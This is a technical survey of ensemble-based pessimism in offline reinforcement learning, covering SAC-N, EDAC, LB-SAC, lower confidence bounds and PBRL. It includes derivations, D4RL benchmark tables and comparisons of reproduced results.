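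This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, but some evidence suggests that priors help them too. Bai and colleagues added random priors to their offline method and tested it on 15 D4RL datasets. The average normalised score rose from 74.4 to 76.7, and the average standard deviation between training runs fell from 5.3 to 2.4. The steadier training seems the clearer benefit. In *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weng (2023) designed the prior networks to differ as much as possible at the start. These outperformed random priors, but the tests used tasks where the agent could explore. Extra disagreement near familiar actions is mostly harmless for exploration, but it leads to needless caution in offline learning.

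Priors may matter more when all the critics train towards one target. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that identical value functions can then minimize the training loss. To prevent this, they suggest stopping early, using a prior, or adding a term that keeps the value functions different.

### EDAC: diversifying the gradients

EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), an algorithm by An and colleagues, diversifies the slopes of the critics. An and colleagues also tried the more obvious term, which rewards critics for giving different values, but it failed. Such a term would drive the critics apart on logged actions too.

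In experiments, the minimum rule sometimes needed 500 critics on hopper. The action gradient gⱼ of critic j is the direction in which changing the action raises that critic's estimate fastest. In smaller ensembles, these gradients tended to point the same way, and the more closely they aligned, the worse the policy performed. To see why alignment matters, suppose the building also has a fan, so an action consists of two numbers, heater power and fan speed.

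Assume that all the critics agree on the value of a logged action a. Now take a small step of size k in the direction w, a vector of length 1. To first order,

Qⱼ(s, a + kw) ≈ Q(s,a) + k⟨w, gⱼ⟩

where ⟨w, gⱼ⟩ is the slope of critic j in that direction. Since Q(s,a) is the same for every critic, all the variance comes from the slopes:

Var(Qⱼ(s, a + kw)) ≈ k² wᵀVw

V is the covariance matrix of the critics' gradients. Two critics with gradients (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with respect to heat and fan speed disagree about a faster fan but give the same estimate for more heat. Any rule based on their spread would subtract nothing for a small increase in heat, even if the log contained no such action.

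An and colleagues derived a general bound for gradients scaled to length 1. Let 1 − ε be the smallest cosine similarity between any two gradients, so that a small ε means that they all point in nearly the same direction. The average gradient ḡ then satisfies

‖ḡ‖² = (1/N²) Σ ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ ≥ (1/N²)[N + N(N − 1)(1 − ε)] = 1 − ε(N − 1)/N

because the sum contains N products of a gradient with itself, each equal to 1, and N(N − 1) others that are at least 1 − ε. The total variance of the gradients is their average squared distance from ḡ, which works out as 1 − ‖ḡ‖². It is therefore at most ε(N − 1)/N.

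This total is also the sum of the variances along |A| perpendicular directions, where |A| is the number of action dimensions. The smallest of these can't exceed their average. So there is always some direction in which

Var ≤ k²ε(N − 1)/(N|A|)

For example, in hopper, which has three action dimensions, the standard deviation in that direction is at most about 0.04 with ten critics, ε = 0.02 and a step of 0.5. An LCB with β = 2 would subtract no more than 0.08, while a single critic's estimate can change by up to 0.5 over the same step, so the policy can exploit an error in that direction with almost no penalty.

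EDAC adds a penalty to the critics' usual training loss, averaged over the logged states and actions:

(η/(N − 1)) Σ ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩, summed over all i ≠ j

Each term is the cosine similarity of two critics' gradients, and η sets the strength of the penalty. With η = 0, EDAC is SAC with the minimum of N critics. An and colleagues would have preferred to maximise the smallest variance itself, but this required too much computation during training. The sum of cosines equals ‖Σgᵢ‖² − N, so it can be computed without comparing every pair.

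The penalty doesn't guarantee that the gradients spread evenly over all directions, although the *Supplementary Material for Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) argues that a sufficiently strong penalty has this effect. The penalty reaches its minimum whenever the gradients cancel out, which also happens if half of them point towards more heat and half towards less. The critics would then disagree strongly about heat but not at all about the fan. Too few critics also leave gaps, since N gradients can vary in at most N − 1 independent directions. An and colleagues used 20 critics for a robotic hand with 24 action dimensions, which leaves at least five directions without any first-order disagreement. EDAC still performed well on that task despite these gaps.

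On hopper, EDAC used 50 critics, while the minimum rule alone had used 200 to 500. The penalty made this reduction possible on the medium dataset, where 50 critics scored 7 without it and 102 with η = 1. On the two replay datasets, 50 critics scored over 100 even without the penalty, so it mattered mainly for the less varied data. EDAC took 31 seconds per 1,000 training steps and used 1.8 GB of memory, compared with 44 seconds and 5.1 GB for 500 critics.

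Too strong a penalty makes the policy over-conservative. Raising η from 1 to 5 reduced the score on medium-replay from 101 to 21. This is probably because, when the gradients point in every direction, any move away from a logged action lowers at least one critic's estimate and therefore the minimum, so the policy stays close to the logged actions. Staying close works for expert data, where hopper scored about 110 at every η from 0.5 to 5, but not for data from a mediocre controller.

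Zheng (2025), in *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks*, combined the penalty with TD7, a successor of TD3, and with a term that keeps the policy near logged actions early in training and then fades. Chenreddy and Delage adapted the penalty to problems with a finite list of actions, where gradients with respect to the action don't exist, by using the differences in value between the logged action and all the others. Yu and colleagues instead push the critics apart at actions that the current policy proposes. They also make the last layer of each network random, so that one network can supply many value estimates and they need only a handful of networks. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses a term that keeps the critics' variance low in one environment and high in a different one. The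 last two methods require choosing where the critics should disagree, whereas EDAC uses only logged actions.

### Cheaper ensembles

Separate networks are affordable for small simulated robots but expensive for large models. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tested three cheaper designs that had worked well in ordinary prediction tasks:

- A multi-head network has one shared body and N outputs, one for each critic.
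- A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network receives N copies of the input side by side and returns N estimates. Only its first and last layers differ from those of a single network.
- A batch ensemble shares one large weight matrix per layer. Each critic has its own small vectors, which rescale the layer's inputs and outputs.

They measured training speed relative to a single critic, so 0.5 means half as many training steps per second:

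| Design | 4 critics | 64 critics |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Multi-head | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| MIMO | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.72 | 0.29 |

Batch ensembles save memory but less time, because each policy update still has to evaluate every critic.

On the simulated robots of D4RL, the weight-sharing designs were competitive, and batch ensembles did best. On antmaze, a harder set of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, all three designs failed for most settings, with 4 critics and with 64. The antmaze data consist of runs along arbitrary paths, and the only reward is at the goal, so the policy has to join pieces of different runs. With separate networks, Ghasemipour and colleagues scored about 72 on both large mazes using 64 critics, and 47 and 58 using four. The number of critics was evidently not the problem, since four separate networks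 did better than 64 that shared most of their weights.

Ghasemipour and colleagues didn't establish the cause, but the multi-head design has a weakness. Each critic computes wₖ·φ(s,a), where φ is the output of the shared body and wₖ is that critic's weights. If the body maps an unseen action to almost the same output as a logged one, every critic gives the two actions almost the same value, whatever its weights are, so the critics disagree about the unseen action little more than they do about the logged one.

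Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, is another way to get varied estimates with little compute. Osband and colleagues proved that the spread it produces doesn't change if every record in the dataset is duplicated, so it can't be used to tell one record from a thousand identical ones.

The *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, posted in February 2026, is a more recent attempt at a cheap ensemble, although its journal identifier dates from 2024. Critic k's weight matrix in each layer is

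Wₖ = W ∘ (vₖsₖᵀ)

where W is a matrix that all K critics share, vₖ and sₖ are critic k's own vectors, and ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 shared weights, and each critic adds only 512. Ten critics then need 70,656 weights per layer instead of 655,360. The vectors start as random sequences of +1 and −1, which flip the signs of whole rows and columns of W. The critics therefore begin as quite different functions without any diversity penalty.

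On hopper, this network took 17.8 seconds per 1,000 training steps and 0.97 GB of memory, compared with 103 seconds and 1.8 GB for Bai and colleagues' method. It saves some of that time by updating the policy only every second step. Its average score on 15 D4RL datasets was 83.6, against 71.2 for EDAC. But that version of EDAC had only ten critics. An and colleagues' own results, with up to 50, average 82.9 on the same datasets, so the network's advantage is that it reaches a similar score with much less computation.

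There are two reasons for caution. First, the number of critics needed careful tuning. On walker2d's medium-expert data, 10 critics scored 113 and 5 scored 93, but 15 scored only 23, and both 2 and 20 scored almost zero. An and colleagues had used 20 separate critics on the same dataset without trouble. Second, the network may still fail on antmaze. It multiplies a shared matrix by small vectors for each critic, just as the batch ensembles that failed there do, and it was tested only on the three simulated robots.

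### What disagreement misses

Even separate networks can agree on a wrong value when the dataset is narrow. If an expert ran the building, nearly every record leads to a high return, and the critics may all extrapolate high values to settings that the expert avoided. Osband and colleagues' example with zero rewards has the same structure. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that expert datasets could require an extra term similar to CQL's. The rank-one network also needed an extra term on expert data, one that makes logged actions more likely under the policy. Another possible remedy is to force the critics to differ, as EDAC's penalty does. On hopper's expert data, 50 critics scored 2 without the penalty and 110 with it.

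A larger dataset doesn't help if the old controller consistently avoided certain actions. Chenreddy and Delage use the example of a machine that wears out. A cautious operator replaces it early, so the records contain no data on running an old machine, and ten more years of the same practice wouldn't add any. The critics can only estimate the value of running an old machine by extrapolating, and their disagreement depends on how their networks extrapolate.

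How much critics disagree where data are missing can depend on design choices unrelated to the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed this with a policy that moves along a line towards a reward, using data with a gap in the middle. Estimates should be uncertain before the gap, because the policy still has to cross it, and more certain after it. Networks of moderate width showed this pattern. When the networks were widened from 32 to 32,768 units, one way of scaling the weights made the disagreement very small and the pattern disappeared, but with another the pattern persisted even in the widest networks.

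The last difficulty is randomness in the environment. The critics' disagreement should reflect only epistemic uncertainty, but Chenreddy and Delage object that ensembles often mix it with this randomness. For example, critics trained on resampled data disagree more when there are fewer records (smaller n) or noisier outcomes (larger σ), as the standard error σ/√n suggests. Both make the average less certain, so a larger deduction is reasonable, but the spread alone isn't enough to tell which one is responsible.

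*UNIQ* (2026) tries to separate variation in outcomes from epistemic uncertainty. It trains critics for different expectiles, which are averages that weight errors above and below them unequally. The gap between a high and a low expectile indicates how much outcomes vary, and the method uses a separate signal for epistemic uncertainty.

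## Taking the minimum of N critics

The minimum rule is easy to add to SAC, which already trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. It only requires raising the number of critics from two to N. An and colleagues did this in 2021 and called the result SAC-N. It outperformed more elaborate offline methods on the standard robot datasets.

### SAC-N line by line

Each training step starts with a random batch of logged transitions (s, a, r, s′). SAC's policy is random: its network outputs a probability distribution over actions. For each transition, the program draws an action a′ from this distribution at s′ and computes one target for all N critics:

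y = r + γ [ minⱼ Q′ⱼ(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

Q′ⱼ is the target network of critic j. The program takes the minimum separately for each transition, so the critic with the lowest estimate can differ between transitions.

The last term is the entropy bonus. π(a′|s′) is the probability density of a′ under the policy, so −log π(a′|s′) is high for actions that the policy rarely takes. Its average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, and α sets the weight of the bonus. Suppose the reward is 0.2, three critics estimate 10.4, 10.0 and 9.8, α is 0.1 and log π(a′|s′) is −1. The target uses the lowest estimate, 9.8, so it is 0.2 + 0.99 × (9.8 + 0.1) = 10.0.

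Next, every critic i moves towards this target by reducing its squared error, averaged over the batch:

Lᵢ = average of (Qᵢ(s, a) − y)²

All the critics get the same transitions and the same targets, so they differ only because they started from different random weights.

The policy update uses the minimum again. For each logged state, the program draws a new action ã from the policy and changes the policy to increase

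minⱼ Qⱼ(s, ã) − α log π(ã|s)

The program computes the action ã from the policy network's outputs and independent noise, so that it can calculate how a small change in the network would change the action and, in turn, the lowest estimate. Finally, each target network moves a small step towards its critic.

SAC includes an entropy bonus to keep an online agent exploring. An offline agent can't explore, and the bonus pushes its policy to spread probability onto actions that aren't in the log. SAC-N has no term that keeps the policy near the logged actions, so only the minimum over the critics discourages it from choosing unseen ones.

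### Maxmin Q-learning

Using N to control the bias of the estimates is slightly older than SAC-N. In 2020, Lan and colleagues proposed Maxmin Q-learning for agents that can still explore. Its target takes the lowest estimate for each action and then the highest of these across actions:

y = r + γ maxₐ′ minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′)

Suppose that M actions have the same true value and that each estimate has an independent error, uniformly distributed between −τ and τ. Lan and colleagues proved that the target is then too high on average by

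γτ(1 − 2t), where t = M(M − 1)⋯1 / [(M + 1/N)(M − 1 + 1/N)⋯(1 + 1/N)]

For ten actions, the factor 1 − 2t is 0.82 with one critic, almost zero with four, and −0.50 with ten. It approaches −1 as N grows, because no error can be lower than −τ.

Lan and colleagues wanted the bias to be near zero and chose N between 2 and 9 in their experiments with neural networks. They also showed that underestimation can do harm. In a small test problem, one choice led to a state whose rewards were very noisy but slightly better on average than the alternative. Double Q-learning undervalued that state and settled on the worse choice.

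Offline methods deliberately underestimate values rather than aim for zero bias. They may need far more critics to do this than the formula suggests, because the critics in SAC-N share every batch and every target. Lan and colleagues, by contrast, updated each value function on its own random samples to keep the errors nearly independent.

### Why more critics mean more caution

A larger N works because it lowers value estimates more where the critics disagree more. Lowering every action's value by the same amount would not change which action the policy prefers. Suppose the critics' standard deviation is 0.2 for a logged action and 2 for an unseen one. Under the normal approximation, the minimum of ten critics is about 0.3 below the mean for the logged action and 3.1 below it for the unseen one. With five hundred critics, these amounts rise to about 0.6 and 6.1, so the gap between them grows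 from 2.8 to 5.5.

An and colleagues also measured this effect by comparing random actions with actions from the policy that had collected the data. With ten critics, taking the minimum lowered the value estimates of the random actions much more than those of the policy's actions throughout training, and this difference grew as N rose from 3 to 20.

The deduction grows very slowly with N, however. *UNIQ* gives the approximate rate as √(2 log N) standard deviations. The chance of a normal draw falling more than x standard deviations below the mean shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), so the lowest of N draws is likely to be about x standard deviations below the mean, where N × e^(−x²/2) is about 1. Solving for x gives √(2 log N). This is somewhat too high for realistic ensembles (3.5 instead of 3.0 for 500 critics), but it shows why a large deduction needs many critics. To subtract x standard deviations,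 N must grow roughly like e^(x²/2). With the more accurate approximation that An and colleagues use, subtracting one standard deviation takes about 4 critics, two take 27, three take 450, and four would take about 19,000.

*UNIQ* also objects that a larger N increases the multiplier for every action. If 500 critics are needed to keep the policy away from one dangerous group of actions, the same multiplier applies to good actions about which the critics disagree for harmless reasons.

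### Results on the simulated robots

An and colleagues tested SAC-N on all 18 D4RL datasets for halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d, with four training runs per dataset and 3 million steps per run. The average normalised score was 16.2 for ordinary SAC, 73.7 for CQL (the strongest earlier method in their comparison), 84.5 for SAC-N and 85.2 for EDAC. The following table averages the scores over the three robots for each type of dataset. "Imitation" is a policy that copies the logged actions.

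| Dataset type | Imitation | SAC | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.4 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 27.0 | 23.4 |
| Medium | 56.1 | 18.6 | 62.8 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Medium-replay | 24.8 | 2.6 | 69.5 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Full-replay | 50.5 | 51.9 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 96.6 |
| Medium-expert | 62.7 | 10.3 | 100.3 | 111.3 | 110.6 |
| Expert | 102.7 | 0.2 | 104.4 | 107.6 | 110.7 |

SAC-N gained 22 points over CQL on medium data but only 3 on expert data, where imitation already scores over 100. This fits the argument that an ensemble can let the policy depart from the logged actions when that is safe. An and colleagues also found that SAC-N and EDAC chose from a wider range of actions than CQL did. Broad data can make a large ensemble unnecessary, however. On halfcheetah's full-replay data, ordinary SAC scored 86.8 and SAC-N 84.5.

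Ensemble size alone doesn't explain the improvement. An and colleagues also tested REM, which uses random weighted averages of its critics instead of their minimum. With up to 1,000 critics, REM's average score was 6.2. Adding critics to CQL didn't help much either. With 100 critics instead of two, its score on hopper's medium data fell from 62 to 44, probably because CQL's own penalty and the minimum together made the policy too conservative.

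The averages for SAC-N combine results from very different values of N. The *Supplementary Material for Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* reports 10 critics on halfcheetah, 20 on most walker2d datasets, 100 on walker2d's expert data, and 200 or 500 on hopper. An and colleagues kept N as constant as they could for each robot, so some ensembles were larger than necessary. On the replay datasets, five critics or fewer were enough. They still chose N from a different list of candidates for hopper than for the other two robots. Someone who has only logged data and no simulator can't tune N this way.

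### Weak results and failed reruns

SAC-N did much worse on some of D4RL's Adroit tasks, in which a robotic hand handles a pen, a hammer, a door or a ball. The pen-human dataset contains only 25 human demonstrations, about 5,000 transitions. SAC-N scored 9.5 on it, compared with 52.1 for EDAC and 25.8 for imitation. An and colleagues suggest that the small dataset may be part of the reason. On pen-cloned, where half of the data come from a policy that imitates the demonstrations, SAC-N scored 64.1 and EDAC 68.2, both well above CQL. On the hammer, door and ball tasks, SAC-N scored about zero with both the human and cloned datasets.

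These Adroit scores also depended on special settings. An and colleagues stopped training after 200,000 steps because CQL got worse after that. For SAC-N, they borrowed from CQL a less cautious target that takes the best of several sampled next actions. EDAC's diversity penalty was 1,000 on pen-human, compared with 5 or less on the simulated robots.

Later reruns were much less favourable. *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022), a library of offline algorithms, compared ten methods on four groups of D4RL tasks. On pen-human, EDAC scored only 5 and SAC-N 7. Over all the Adroit tasks, SAC-N averaged 12 and EDAC 19, while imitation averaged 48. SAC-N and EDAC both scored zero on every antmaze task. But SAC-N was the best method on maze2d, a simpler set of mazes, averaging 141 against EDAC's 83.

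Even on the simulated robots, other researchers could not always reproduce the original scores. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote both algorithms and trained each five times. Zheng reran EDAC in 2025 with 1 million steps instead of 3 million. The next table shows some of the disagreements and one dataset on which all the EDAC results are similar.

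| Method and dataset | An and colleagues | Tarasov and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues | Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-N, hopper medium | 100.3 | 40.8 | 75.2 | – |
| SAC-N, walker2d expert | 107.4 | – | 3.2 | – |
| EDAC, hopper medium | 101.6 | 101.7 | 100.8 | 95.3 |
| EDAC, hopper expert | 110.1 | – | 4.9 | 96.8 |
| EDAC, halfcheetah expert | 106.8 | – | 2.3 | 3.4 |

Zheng's shorter training may explain some of the differences, since these methods take especially long to train on expert datasets. It can't explain all of them, because EDAC reached 96.8 on hopper's expert data in Zheng's run. The averages of 84.5 and 85.2 are therefore achievable with careful settings, but a new user shouldn't expect them at the first attempt.

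### What a large ensemble costs

A graphics processor can evaluate many small critics in parallel, so the time per step rises much more slowly than N. An and colleagues found that training on hopper with 500 critics took only about twice as long per step as ordinary SAC with two, and used about four times as much memory. But at that speed, 3 million steps take almost 37 hours, and comparing several values of N requires a separate training run for each.

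EDAC uses fewer critics than SAC-N, but its penalty requires the gradient of every critic with respect to the action. On a simulated four-legged robot with 119 state and action dimensions in total, EDAC used more memory with 10 critics than SAC-N did with 50. EDAC can also need more steps to reach its final score, so the time per step can understate its total training time.

Training time depends as much on the software as on the algorithm. Jackson and colleagues compiled the whole training loop with JAX, a numerical computing library, and timed 1 million steps on halfcheetah's medium-expert data. SAC-N took 7.7 minutes, compared with 98.8 in the library by Tarasov and colleagues, and EDAC took 20.8 minutes instead of 113. This made SAC-N almost as fast as ReBRAC, which has only two critics and took 6.8 minutes. However, halfcheetah needs only a small ensemble, and hopper would require more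 computation because it needs a larger one.

### Larger batches instead of more critics

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, reduced the number of critics without any diversity penalty. Their method, LB-SAC, is SAC-N with different optimisation settings. Each training step uses 10,000 transitions instead of 256. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the networks, rises with the square root of the batch size:

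new rate = old rate × √(10,000/256) = 6.25 × old rate

The old rate was 0.0003, so the new one is about 0.0019. The target, the critic loss and the policy objective stay the same.

LB-SAC averaged 86.4 on the 18 robot datasets, slightly above the original scores of SAC-N and EDAC. Nikulin and colleagues also measured how long each method took, on the same type of processor, to come within two points of its reported score. The table gives each method's number of critics and its average time in minutes, calculated from their times for each dataset.

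| Robot | SAC-N critics | SAC-N time | EDAC critics | EDAC time | LB-SAC critics | LB-SAC time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 10 | 153 | 10 | 232 | 2–8 | 20 |
| Walker2d | 20–100 | 117 | 10 | 122 | 4–30 | 39 |
| Hopper | 200–500 | 284 | 50 | 146 | 20–50 | 89 |

Over all 18 datasets, the times average 184 minutes for SAC-N, 167 for EDAC and 50 for LB-SAC. (The paper's row of averages swaps the first two figures.) The large batches don't save memory. In the worst case, LB-SAC used 5.4 GB, slightly more than SAC-N with 500 critics.

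Nikulin and colleagues found that the critics' disagreement about logged actions levels off during training, while their disagreement about random actions keeps growing for a very long time. A small ensemble may therefore become as cautious as a large one if trained for longer, and large batches get it there sooner, which would explain why a larger batch can replace critics. To test this, they trained SAC-N for 10 million steps with ordinary batches and the same number of critics as LB-SAC, and it eventually reached a similar ratio between the two kinds of disagreement. When they raised the learning rate without enlarging the batch, the policy stopped improving at a poor level.

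The multiplier on the critics' disagreement depends on N, but the disagreement also depends on the batch size and the length of training. This makes N harder to interpret as a setting for pessimism. With ten critics, the minimum can be too optimistic after 1 million steps and pessimistic enough after 10 million.

The design of the network also affects how many critics are needed. On hopper's medium data, 50 critics with large batches were not enough, but 25 were enough once Nikulin and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each critic to a standard mean and spread. The same change lowered the score on halfcheetah's medium data by almost 10 points, because the extra pessimism wasn't needed there.

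Even larger batches brought little further benefit. The critics' disagreement about random actions hardly increased between batches of 20,000 and 40,000 transitions, and on some datasets the score began to fall late in training. LB-SAC's results also rely on even finer tuning of N than SAC-N's, with ten or more different values across the 18 datasets.

### The minimum in 2025 and 2026

The two-critic minimum is still common, usually together with a term that keeps the policy near the logged actions. ReBRAC, from 2023, is the main example. It adds such a term to TD3's policy objective and target, and uses the lower of two critics' estimates. *UNIQ* cites it as evidence that two carefully tuned critics can match or exceed EDAC. In reruns by Tarasov and colleagues, ReBRAC averaged higher than EDAC over all the tasks, 76 to 44, but EDAC scored higher on nine simulated robot datasets, 93 to 90.

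Jackson and colleagues accounted for tuning when they compared methods. They trained 20 policies per method with settings drawn at random from a fixed range, then measured how well a user could pick a good policy after a limited number of trial runs. No method was best everywhere, but ReBRAC and IQL, which avoids valuing unseen actions, were the strongest overall. The comparison was slightly unfair to SAC-N because the range for N ended at 200, and An and colleagues had used 500 on hopper's medium data, one of the nine datasets. But a user with few trial runs would also have trouble finding a suitable N, since a value that works on one dataset can fail on another. Jackson and colleagues then replaced ReBRAC's imitation term with one that favours the better logged actions. The resulting method, TD3-AWR, keeps the two-critic minimum and did better than ReBRAC on six of the nine datasets.

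Some methods still take the minimum of a larger number of critics, mostly combined with other techniques, as in the rank-one network of 2026. Zheng's 2025 algorithm takes the minimum of ten critics on all 18 robot datasets, including hopper. It averaged about 84 after 1 million steps, close to EDAC's original score, while Zheng's own run of EDAC averaged 65. Training Zheng's algorithm took about 3.3 hours on an older graphics card. Removing the ensemble made the results much worse, but 20 critics were not reliably better than 10.

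SAC-N and EDAC now serve mainly as baselines, and they are not always rerun. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes both in a large D4RL comparison, but their scores are identical to those Tarasov and colleagues had published, so they are not new evidence. GEM itself uses a lower confidence bound to choose among candidate actions.

Recent comparisons on OGBench, a newer benchmark with mazes, puzzles and object-handling tasks, often leave out the large-N minimum. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for ten other methods on 55 tasks, but not for SAC-N or EDAC. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) also omits both from its seven baselines. Both papers include ReBRAC, which takes the minimum of two critics and adds a term that keeps the policy near the data. ReBRAC scored 91, 88, 51 and 84 on the first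 four tasks in a large maze. A two-critic minimum can therefore work well in mazes with such a term, but these scores are little evidence of how 50 or 500 critics would perform without one.

Some researchers use larger ensembles on OGBench, but with rules other than the minimum. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) trains ten critics and subtracts a multiple of their spread from their mean. On the humanoid robot mazes, it sets the multiplier to zero, which leaves the plain mean.

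## Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation

The lower confidence bound (LCB) is the mean of the critics' estimates minus β times their standard deviation. A designer can make it more pessimistic by raising β instead of adding critics, and can use the same ten critics with β set to 0.1, 1 or 4.

Suppose the critics' estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With β = 0.5, the LCB subtracts an average of 0.28σ for two critics, 0.46σ for ten and 0.49σ for fifty. The amount subtracted soon levels off as critics are added, whereas the minimum keeps falling further below the mean.

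The LCB can also be less pessimistic than the minimum of even two critics. With two critics and β = 0.5, it lies halfway between their mean and minimum, so estimates of 8 and 12 give 9. It is steadier than the minimum because every critic contributes to it. β can also change during training, or differ between logged and unseen actions, while N stays the same.

### Why the same β can be mild or severe

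The cost is a new parameter, and a value of β that works in one method may be far too strong in another. If the penalty enters only the policy update, the program subtracts it once. If it enters the TD target, every earlier state inherits the deduction and adds its own. Suppose the standard deviation s is the same everywhere. The total deduction D then satisfies

D = γ(D + βs), and so D = βs × γ/(1 − γ)

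With γ = 0.99, this is 99βs. A β of 0.01 in the targets therefore lowers values about as much as a β of 1 in the policy update alone. In practice, disagreement varies between states, so the total penalty is larger along a route through poorly covered states than along one through well-covered states.

The scale of the rewards also affects the best choice of β, though less directly. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the correct values ten times larger and, ideally, the critics' standard deviation too, so the same β would still fit. In practice, the random starting weights, any fixed prior networks and the weight of SAC's entropy bonus don't scale with the rewards. Their influence relative to the rewards therefore changes, and β may need tuning again.

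### The standard deviation in linear problems

In some simple problems, the standard deviation is exactly the right quantity to subtract. Suppose Q(s,a) = φᵀw, where φ is a list of d known features of the state and action, and w is a list of unknown weights. Our prior is that the weights are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Record i has features φᵢ and a target bᵢ, which equals φᵢᵀw plus normal noise with standard deviation 1.

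Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of w by the density of the targets given w. The logarithm of this product is, up to a constant,

−½λ‖w‖² − ½ Σ (φᵢᵀw − bᵢ)²

The terms that are quadratic in w add up to −½wᵀΛw, where

Λ = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI

The matrix in this position in the logarithm of a normal density is the inverse of the covariance matrix, so the posterior distribution of w has covariance Λ⁻¹. The value φᵀw of an action therefore has variance φᵀΛ⁻¹φ and standard deviation √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

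In linear problems, algorithms with proofs of good offline performance subtract β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). If the critics are draws from the posterior, their standard deviation s estimates the square root, so βs estimates the whole penalty. Bai and colleagues justify the LCB this way. Their derivation fixes the noise at 1, so the square root doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. In the theoretical penalty, β therefore has to account for the scale of the rewards, whereas the standard deviation of real critics already reflects at least part of it.

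A table is a special case. Each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Every visit to a pair adds 1 to its entry on the diagonal of Λ, and all the other entries off the diagonal stay at zero. After n visits, the entry is n + λ, so the standard deviation is

1/√(n + λ)

| Visits n | λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 10.000 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.995 |
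| 25 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Going from 25 visits to 400 multiplies the data by 16 and divides the penalty by 4. λ hardly matters after 25 visits, but the penalty for an unvisited state-action pair depends entirely on λ, and the data can't be used to choose it. This is a problem because unvisited pairs are the main concern in offline learning.

When actions share features, the penalty can differ between unseen actions. Suppose the value of heating on a cold morning is linear in heater power, so that φ = (1, x), where x is the power minus 30%, in units of 10 percentage points. The log has 50 records at 20% power and 50 at 40%, and λ is 1. Λ is then diagonal with both entries equal to 101, and the standard deviation is √((1 + x²)/101). It is 0.10 at 30% power, 0.14 at 40%, 0.22 at 50% and 0.51 at 80%. The standard deviation is lowest at 30%, which isn't in the log, and a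 small step beyond the logged range raises it only slightly. A table would give 30% and 80% the same standard deviation of 1.

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation only works if the true value is a linear function of power. If the office overheats above 60% power, every posterior draw is wrong at 80%, and the standard deviation doesn't include that error.

### What the guarantee requires

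Bai and colleagues consider problems with T steps and rewards between 0 and 1. The error in a single backup is the difference between the true average of the reward plus the next value and the estimate of that average from the data. Their guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the penalty is at least as large as this error for every state and action. The resulting policy then falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path.

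They prove that β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) meets this requirement if the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features and β is of the order T√d log(T/ξ). Their version replaces the term λI with artificial records of unseen actions, which must cover every direction of the features and have exactly correct targets.

Neural networks don't meet these conditions. They learn their features during training, so there is no fixed Λ, and critics that start from different random weights are not exact posterior draws. The correct target for an unseen action also depends on what the building would do at 80% power, which the log doesn't contain.

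The β in the theory is also too large to be practical. With 100 steps, ten features and ξ = 5%, T√d log(T/ξ) is about 2,400, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Leaving out that constant, the penalty in a table with ten entries would be about 120 after 400 visits, more than the maximum possible return of 100. The theory supports subtracting more where data are scarce, but in practice the coefficients come from tuning. Chen and colleagues note in their 2026 monograph that sharp guarantees exist only for relatively basic settings, and they work mostly with tables. Even with tables, many standard versions of Q-learning need more data than the theoretical optimum in some cases.

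### PBRL: an extra loss on the policy's own actions

Bai and colleagues' method, PBRL (pessimistic bootstrapping for offline reinforcement learning), dates from 2022 and builds on SAC. It trains ten critics. For a logged transition, critic k has the target

yₖ = r + γ[ Q′ₖ(s′, a′) − β_in u′(s′, a′) ]

where u′ is the standard deviation of the ten target networks' estimates. Each critic uses its own next value, but the penalty is the same for all of them. The coefficient β_in is only 0.01. It falls just below the limit of 0.0101 that guarantees convergence in a table when γ is 0.99.

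Bai and colleagues found that this penalty alone didn't control the values of unseen actions, so they added a second loss. For each logged state, the program draws ten actions from the current policy and moves each critic towards

zₖ = max( 0, Qₖ(s, a) − β_ood u(s, a) )

where u is the standard deviation of the current critics. Nobody knows the reward or the next state for these actions, so the target is simply the critic's own estimate minus a penalty. When the critic moves down, its next target is lower still, so the pressure continues for as long as the critics disagree. Training on the logged actions can pull the values back up, since both kinds of action share one network. Where the critics agree, the second loss does almost nothing. CQL's penalty, by contrast, applies whether or not there is any sign of uncertainty.

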